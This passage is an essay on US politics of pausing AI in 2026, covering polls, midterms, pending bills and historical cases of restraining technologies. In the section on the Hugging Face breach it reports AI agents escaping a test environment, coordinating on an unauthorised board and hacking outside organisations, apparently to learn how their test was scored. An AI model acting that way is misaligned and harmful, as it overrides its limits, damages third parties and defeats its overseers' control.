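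Trump sounded more flexible in November, after Republicans lost both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, and he was open to working with Democrats on them, provided that regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He added that China had no guardrails (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). Trump did not specify which guardrails he would accept, and guardrails are not a pause. But his condition would rule out a unilateral American pause more clearly than it would rule out limits that bound China equally.

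On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They could meet both deadlines without slowing the training of new models.

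## Whether evidence of danger produces enough political support

In polls, about half of Americans already thought in 2023 that AI was developing too fast, and most think so now, yet Congress has passed no law to slow it. This fits poorly with the view, common in debates about when to pause AI, that an early pause would fail because too few voters want it. People in these debates also often assume that voters would support a late pause because the danger would be plain. The events of 2026 partly test that assumption, because AI agents attacked real organisations that summer and a national election followed within four months.

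### What Americans say they want

Pollsters ask about the pace of AI in slightly different ways. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports how fast voters think the country is taking up AI, while Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers how fast the technology itself is advancing. Pew, Blue Rose Research (2026) and the 2023 survey in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* counted unsure respondents. YouGov (2026) and the AP-NORC Center (reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) published no such category. The last column leaves out unsure respondents to make the polls easier to compare.

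| Poll | Date | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS survey | 2023 | US respondents | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 63% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research | 11 March 2026 | 6,594 people online | 57% | 26% | 2% | 67% |
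| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, between the last two polls, and the share of respondents who said "too fast" was no higher afterwards. The polling firms and question wordings differ too much for a change of a few points to be meaningful, but a large shift would probably have shown up.

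Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years, and only the under-30s kept growing more worried after that. Greater use has not reassured people, even though the share of adults using chatbots grew from 33% to 49% in under two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

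*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, after the attack. Of those polled, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. A three-point rise could be chance in a sample of that size.

Wanting AI to slow down is also very different from wanting a pause. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, which leaves about a third with no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

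A halt polls better when the only alternative is no rules at all. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a poll in which people preferred banning more powerful systems to leaving development unregulated. But when they were also offered a middle option, requiring companies to get a government board's approval before releasing advanced models, 73% chose it.

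Rivalry with China weakens public support for limiting AI but doesn't reverse it. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, asked people whether they preferred to limit AI or develop it as quickly as possible, then asked again after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% chose staying ahead of the world.

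People seem to want both slower AI development and an American lead over China. A mutual slowdown could provide both, as could a unilateral one for as long as the lead lasted. A long unilateral pause could not provide both, and a politician who proposed one would have to defend it to voters who want to beat China.

### Where two popular figures come from

After the midterm elections, Wiblin argued that policy was very different from what voters wanted. He said that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development.

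The first claim is closest to Pew's survey of February 2026. Pew used "roughly two-thirds" in the title of its chart, but the figure in the chart is 63%, with 2% answering "too slowly". Somebody may have converted "two-thirds" to 67%. The same Pew report also gives 67% as the share of Americans with little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI, as University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* notes. Blue Rose's results come to 67% and 2% if unsure respondents are excluded, though nothing suggests that Wiblin did that calculation. The mistake, if it is one, is small and doesn't affect his argument.

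Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

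According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, Gallup interviewed people between 25 April and 5 May 2025. That was more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, so the result can't show that the attack changed anyone's mind. The question also combined AI safety with data security and did not specify any rules, so someone who wants companies to protect medical records could agree with it and still oppose a limit on training. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

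### How much AI moved votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

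That makes 56%, the figure Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives for AI and data centres together. It could include both voters who feared superintelligence and voters who feared higher electricity bills. People also tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it, and they can call several issues crucial at once. When voters have to rank their concerns, AI comes lower. Nazzaro and Frazin write that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were all ahead of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most significant cause of the swing.

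Opposition to data centres was very strong. In the NBC poll, 76% would oppose a new one in their community. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41 local measures to restrict data centres, in ten states, and reports that the industry won only one contest, in Harwood, North Dakota. Counts differ between trackers, and some measures only advise officials to act. Democrats who had campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. Texas matters most because it accounts for about a quarter of the data centre capacity that companies plan to open in the United States by 2030.

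State moratoriums could slow AI somewhat, and voters have shown that they will support them. But they are a poorly targeted way to reduce the danger, because companies could build in other states and could still train stronger models in the data centres they already have. Leicht warned about this mismatch between popular grievances and catastrophic risk.

AI also gives neither party an obvious advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither (Pointer 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). A party that expects little reward for passing a difficult law will usually prioritize other issues.

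### When a disaster changes the law

Political scientists have studied why some disasters lead to new laws and others don't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon wrote that the problems officials notice, the solutions specialists work on, and the political mood develop more or less separately. A large change becomes possible when all three come together, which he called a policy window. People who get what they want often had a proposal ready before the window opened.

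Policy windows close quickly. Officials may believe they have dealt with the problem, or they may try, fail and move on. An election can replace the people who cared, and sometimes nobody has a workable proposal. The economist Anthony Downs had earlier described how the public's enthusiasm for solving a problem fades once people see what they would have to give up to solve it.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest that worse harm could follow, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland found that their political consequences depended heavily on whether an organised group was already working on the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 gave environmental groups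 vivid pictures of damage, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after more than a decade of stalemate. No comparable group of specialists was working on hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

A law can fail even when it has strong public support and follows a horrifying event. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, around 90% of people polled supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate bill got 54 votes and needed 60. Congress did pass a narrower gun law in 2022, a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists that law among several that both parties supported after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and says crises are the most common occasion for such cooperation. But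 his examples include spending on roads and semiconductor factories, which has little to do with the attack on the Capitol.

### The breach of Hugging Face and what came after

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities, using a model it had not released. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and at first neither company knew what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents a few days later.

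METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is less sinister than a plan to seize power, but hundreds of agents still committed a serious crime for something as trivial as a score.

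At the end of July, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, and OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Both companies paused some of their work in response. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

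The breach was a fairly weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested worse to come, but ordinary people lost nothing they could see, and there were no pictures. Kingdon's account fits 2026 better. He observed that a single event rarely puts a subject on the agenda unless it confirms an existing worry or joins a series of similar events. Lawmakers introduced one bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week in September when employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Wiblin likewise credits the hacks and Coxon's resignation together.

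The events clearly influenced some politicians. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, who wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. By late November, more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents and advise Congress on its response. Public opinion could change less because most people had already been worried for years, so the incidents mainly made officials treat that concern more urgently.

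### The bills and where they stood

The AI Kill Switch Act came first. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

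The bill probably wouldn't have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies to systems a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test with an unreleased model. A system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if its operator offers it to others, have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The law therefore might not cover a company's newest model during the months when it is most dangerous.

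The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would regulate more of what AI developers do internally. They would have to report incidents, assess their models' safety and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. This resembles a legally binding if-then commitment, but the standard for suspension is vague, and the Secretary serves a president who opposes slowing AI development.

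The act's sponsors may split over state laws. As introduced, the act would bar states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. An outline Trahan published in November would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

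Of the three bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, contains a general pause. It would ban superintelligence and stop advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans before development and get approval before public release. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the State Department would also pursue an international ban.

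The bill's definition of superintelligence would cause trouble because its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, and some 2026 models can already do both. Read strictly, the ban might cover products already on sale, depending on how many of the criteria a model had to meet, although its supporters present it as a limit on future machines. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants regulation, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

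| Bill | Could it halt development? | Position around the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | It could shut down covered systems after an incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee; Lieu wants it passed before 3 January |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by emergency order | 11 co-sponsors; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, until a new department has rules in place | Introduced in September; no reported vote |

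All three lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors would have to start again. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried a faster route by planning to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. Any one senator can block such a request. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably impossible in the weeks after them.

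### The votes a law would need

A bill that the president opposes has to clear several hurdles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block a vote. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each house must vote to override him, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives when everyone votes. Wiblin set out these numbers when he expected at least 250 House Democrats. With the later count, and with every Democrat in favour, they come to this:

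| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Overcome a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Four Republican senators might support a pause, including Hawley, Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, who have all pushed for action on AI. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans, a quarter of those in the Senate, if every Democrat voted yes. Each Democrat who voted no would add one to that number, so supporters would need 13 Republicans if Warner and Fetterman, who rejected the Sanders data centre bill, also opposed a pause.

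In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If the same share of Republican senators voted to slow it down, that would be 24 votes, more than twice what an override requires. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI "very serious." Even that share would correspond to about 13 senators and 50 representatives, just enough in the Senate. By this measure, public concern is already high enough for a veto-proof law.

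However, senators don't vote like a sample of their party's supporters. A Republican senator who defies Trump risks a primary challenge from people who care a great deal about loyalty to him, while few voters are likely to punish the same senator for inaction on AI. Voters who agree that AI is moving too fast may also want different remedies, such as job protection, audits or a total ban, and a senator can satisfy many of them with a much weaker bill.

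Congressional procedure also slowed a response in 2026. Republicans controlled the House, and Speaker Mike Johnson let it leave for a six-week recess in September, just as interest peaked. This Congress ends about five and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 2.6-fold in that time. Democrats will control the agenda from January, but some of their incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

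Measures that spread the benefits widely and don't restrict AI development have done better. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that changes federal permitting and would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That was more than the 67 votes needed to override a veto, though the vote only opened debate.

Wiblin suggests several ways Congress could act without having to override a veto. It could pass measures both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft, or attach AI provisions to bills that keep the government or the armed forces funded. The Senate could question and reject nominees for AI-related posts. Both houses could make company staff testify under oath about unpublished safety tests and incidents, including one in which Wiblin says a swarm of agents took over an OpenAI research cluster.

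The funding route has a mixed precedent. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Lawmakers will fight for a bill they need, even against a president of their own party, but they may also drop a disputed AI clause to protect the rest of it. In late 2026, the provisions most likely to be added to the defence bill concerned chip exports to China. These could lengthen the American lead but would not slow American companies.

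### Writing the law before the next warning shot

Wiblin doesn't think these routes are enough to bring about the slowdown he wants when AI is near human level. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or finding a supermajority to override him, will take another demonstration at least as shocking as the events of 2026. That might be an attack that interrupts everyday services or, at worst, a pandemic caused by an AI. He argues that if politicians' willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, many people should spend their time now drafting laws for that moment.

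Attention fades quickly, which supports Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it had an exception that almost exactly matched the incident. Someone with a few quiet months could check whether a draft would have applied to each known incident.

Wiblin also expects a severe incident to change the politics. Today's bills mostly try to improve safety while interfering with business as little as possible. After an incident, an angry public might want interference for its own sake, and politicians who had never worked on AI would be writing the rules. They would need a simple message, and he thinks it would be "ban superintelligence". Lawyers would then have to define superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard that is. Too broad a definition could outlaw useful products and provoke a backlash,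 while one that is too narrow could let companies continue the work that caused the alarm.

A ready draft can also serve people whose aims have little to do with the disaster. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, agencies that want military control of the technology will have their own drafts, and so will companies that want rules their competitors can't afford to follow. An expiry date would at least make a later Congress reconsider a hurried law, though companies could also wait for the law to expire.

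The plan still depends on a warning shot severe enough to change votes but mild enough to leave time for the law to work. Wiblin thinks companies might fully automate AI research as early as 2027, the first year of the new Congress. He therefore wants California to act immediately as a stopgap, since a state law does not need Trump's signature.

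## Whether technologies were restrained before their harms were visible

If Congress will restrict AI only after another shock, an early pause has to wait until AI has hurt people. The history of other technologies gives some reason to doubt that harm must come first. Scientists and governments have occasionally given up all or part of a technology before it hurt anybody, and they have also pressed ahead with one that had just killed tens of thousands of people.

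In this comparison, a harm is visible once it has happened and people outside the field blame the technology for it. A forecast or laboratory result does not count, even if it frightens specialists.

### Genetic engineering in the 1970s

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford reported joining DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed this when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, even though nobody had fallen ill and it was unclear whether anyone would.

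Two years later, as the method was spreading to other laboratories, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*. Most of molecular biology could continue, but they asked researchers everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, the first would create self-copying rings of DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The second would combine DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself.

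The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium on recombinant DNA research as the first voluntary one in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so "universally observed" means only that no breach came to light. But the field was small, its members knew roughly what their rivals were doing, and a scientist who cheated could hardly have published the result.

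The full pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. For the riskier work, this meant sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as the work continued without the feared accidents.

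Some scientists thought even this restraint would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier Asilomar meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. He thought researchers should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died.

The scientists also paused their work at a convenient time. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the first large genetic engineering company, Genentech, was founded in 1976. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and one team in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. If Berg's letter calling for the moratorium had come three years later, he would have been asking companies and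 their investors to stop as well.

### Blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs since the Vietnam War. By the early 1990s, several were also developing lasers that could blind soldiers from a distance. The International Committee of the Red Cross began holding expert meetings on these weapons in 1989. Eye injuries from laboratory accidents left little doubt about the harm the weapons would do, but no army had used them on any scale.

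In October 1995 states adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser at about the same time. A Chinese state company offered a portable one for sale that year and later stopped making it. More than 100 states have joined the protocol, and no army is confirmed to have used such a weapon in battle in the three decades since.

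The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons has no inspectors. It doesn't forbid research or production, and it exempts blindness that is incidental to the legitimate use of other lasers. Armies kept their rangefinders and the lasers they aim at enemy sensors, and they could still develop "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. They gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. The ban shows that governments will forgo a weapon because of a harm they can easily imagine, at least when they don't need the weapon much.

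### Mirror bacteria

A more recent effort concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can build yet. Many of the molecules of life could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 experts, including Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that these would be safe, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*. They published 299 pages of technical analysis with the warning and estimated that the ability to create such organisms was at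 least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

Their recommendation puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build the organism. It also has no end date, unlike the 1974 moratorium, which was meant to last until a conference could examine the risks.

Scientists would give up little by not creating mirror bacteria. The 38 experts judged the foreseeable benefits limited, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Several of the experts once worked towards mirror life themselves, and they do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a 2026 strategy from the think tank RAND, says that some laboratories have stated the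 goal of building a viable mirror cell.

The objections resemble those to an early AI pause. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that some researchers thought it imprudent to call for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image systems, told Chemistry World that he supported caution but did not expect a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have pointed out that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure might also make it less able to infect ordinary cells.

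Institutions have nevertheless moved quickly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work, ECOticias reports. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization said in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. A month later, in a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

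The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for several types of dangerous experiment, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers must attest in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say do not. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a prohibited experiment could lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

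According to another footnote, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. The policy also generally does not restrict research done purely on computers. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the new rules, reported in September that no government had banned mirror-life research by law. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens, as saying that the policy might be too loose or too strict in practice.

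The next steps are harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes that a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders will prepare the way for government action. RAND wants the United States to work with China first, because any country could cause the catastrophe and a group of allies acting alone might provoke a race. The July policy also cuts off federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu (虎嗅网) takes to include China. The policy does not prohibit international collaboration. Specialists who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but were still debating which of the research steps leading to one should be allowed. The discussion continued at a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

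The restraint has held for two years, but nobody could have broken it in that time. It will first be tested when a laboratory has most of the parts and wants to assemble them.

### After fallout and the ozone hole

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Its fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Over the next few years, researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in children's teeth.

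The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The pause lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared a long series of tests, which included the largest nuclear explosion ever.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached a lasting agreement after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could watch for violations from outside the other's territory, using satellites and aircraft that sampled the air. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered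 two or three, and the negotiators left underground testing out of the treaty.

The three governments have kept to the treaty for more than sixty years, apart from some leaks of radioactivity from underground tests. France and China did not sign, and China was still testing in the atmosphere in 1980. But the arms race continued. To win over the military and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests. The United States conducted more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Governments had dealt with the harm that voters could see but did little to limit the competition that caused it. The same could happen after an AI warning shot if governments banned, for example, tests of hacking agents on connected networks while companies continued to train stronger models.

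The ozone layer is a more encouraging case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland theorized that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured the loss, but many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in sprays with pumps or other gases, but they had no comparably easy replacement for refrigeration, where CFC use continued.

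In May 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the loss. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time, and later a fund to pay for the change. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which discouraged countries from staying out to attract CFC producers.

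Business resistance to regulating CFCs weakened as substitutes came closer to market. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped researching substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986. Regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made further regulation easier.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting gases, but anyone with suitable instruments can also measure those gases in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

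The American spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol are useful to compare because they restricted the same gases. The US government banned a use that was cheap to give up on the basis of a theory that the gases damaged the ozone layer. Nine years later, it agreed to cut the uses that were expensive to give up, after scientists had measured the ozone hole and the prospects of a substitute had improved. This is only one comparison, but it holds more constant than comparing lasers with bombs.

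### Nuclear and biological weapons

Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the dangers of the atomic bomb unusually clear. Ten months later, in June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

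The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. Baruch's sequence would have required it to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had the weapon and the knowledge to build more. Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Baruch's plan had effectively failed by the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

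In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present agreed. Most thought the United States should never build it, because its destructive power had no limit and using it would amount to genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join the United States in promising not to build it. They thought such a promise could work without inspectors, because existing methods would detect a test. The committee also recommended more work on ordinary atomic bombs, which could already destroy a city.

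President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. By most accounts, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb, and made his decision when they said yes. The debate had taken place in secret, so the public had little chance to support restraint. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955.

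Nobody knows whether Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His view is evidence against a unilateral halt, but weaker evidence against a mutual halt with monitored tests, which the United States never offered.

The United States acted first on biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling them, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

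The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention, then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed thousands of people. Among other things, its scientists tried to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. Berg's letter had asked scientists to hold off from similar experiments for fear of an accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

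### The cases side by side

| Case | Visible harm | Economic stake | Military stake | Substitutes | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None | Small, but about to grow | Not yet prominent | Safer experiments | None beyond colleagues and funders | Seven-month halt, then rules |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Almost none | Small | Small | Ordinary weapons, dazzlers | None | No confirmed use in battle |
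| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | None | Small | Uncertain | Mirror molecules made by other means | Audits of US grant proposals | Untested |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout | Small | Large, but mostly preserved | Underground tests | Air samples and satellites | Held among the three; arms race continued |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Measured ozone loss | Large | Small | Partly ready, then improving | Reports and air measurements | Near-complete phase-out |
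| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two destroyed cities | Uncertain | Very large | None | International ownership and inspection | Never adopted |
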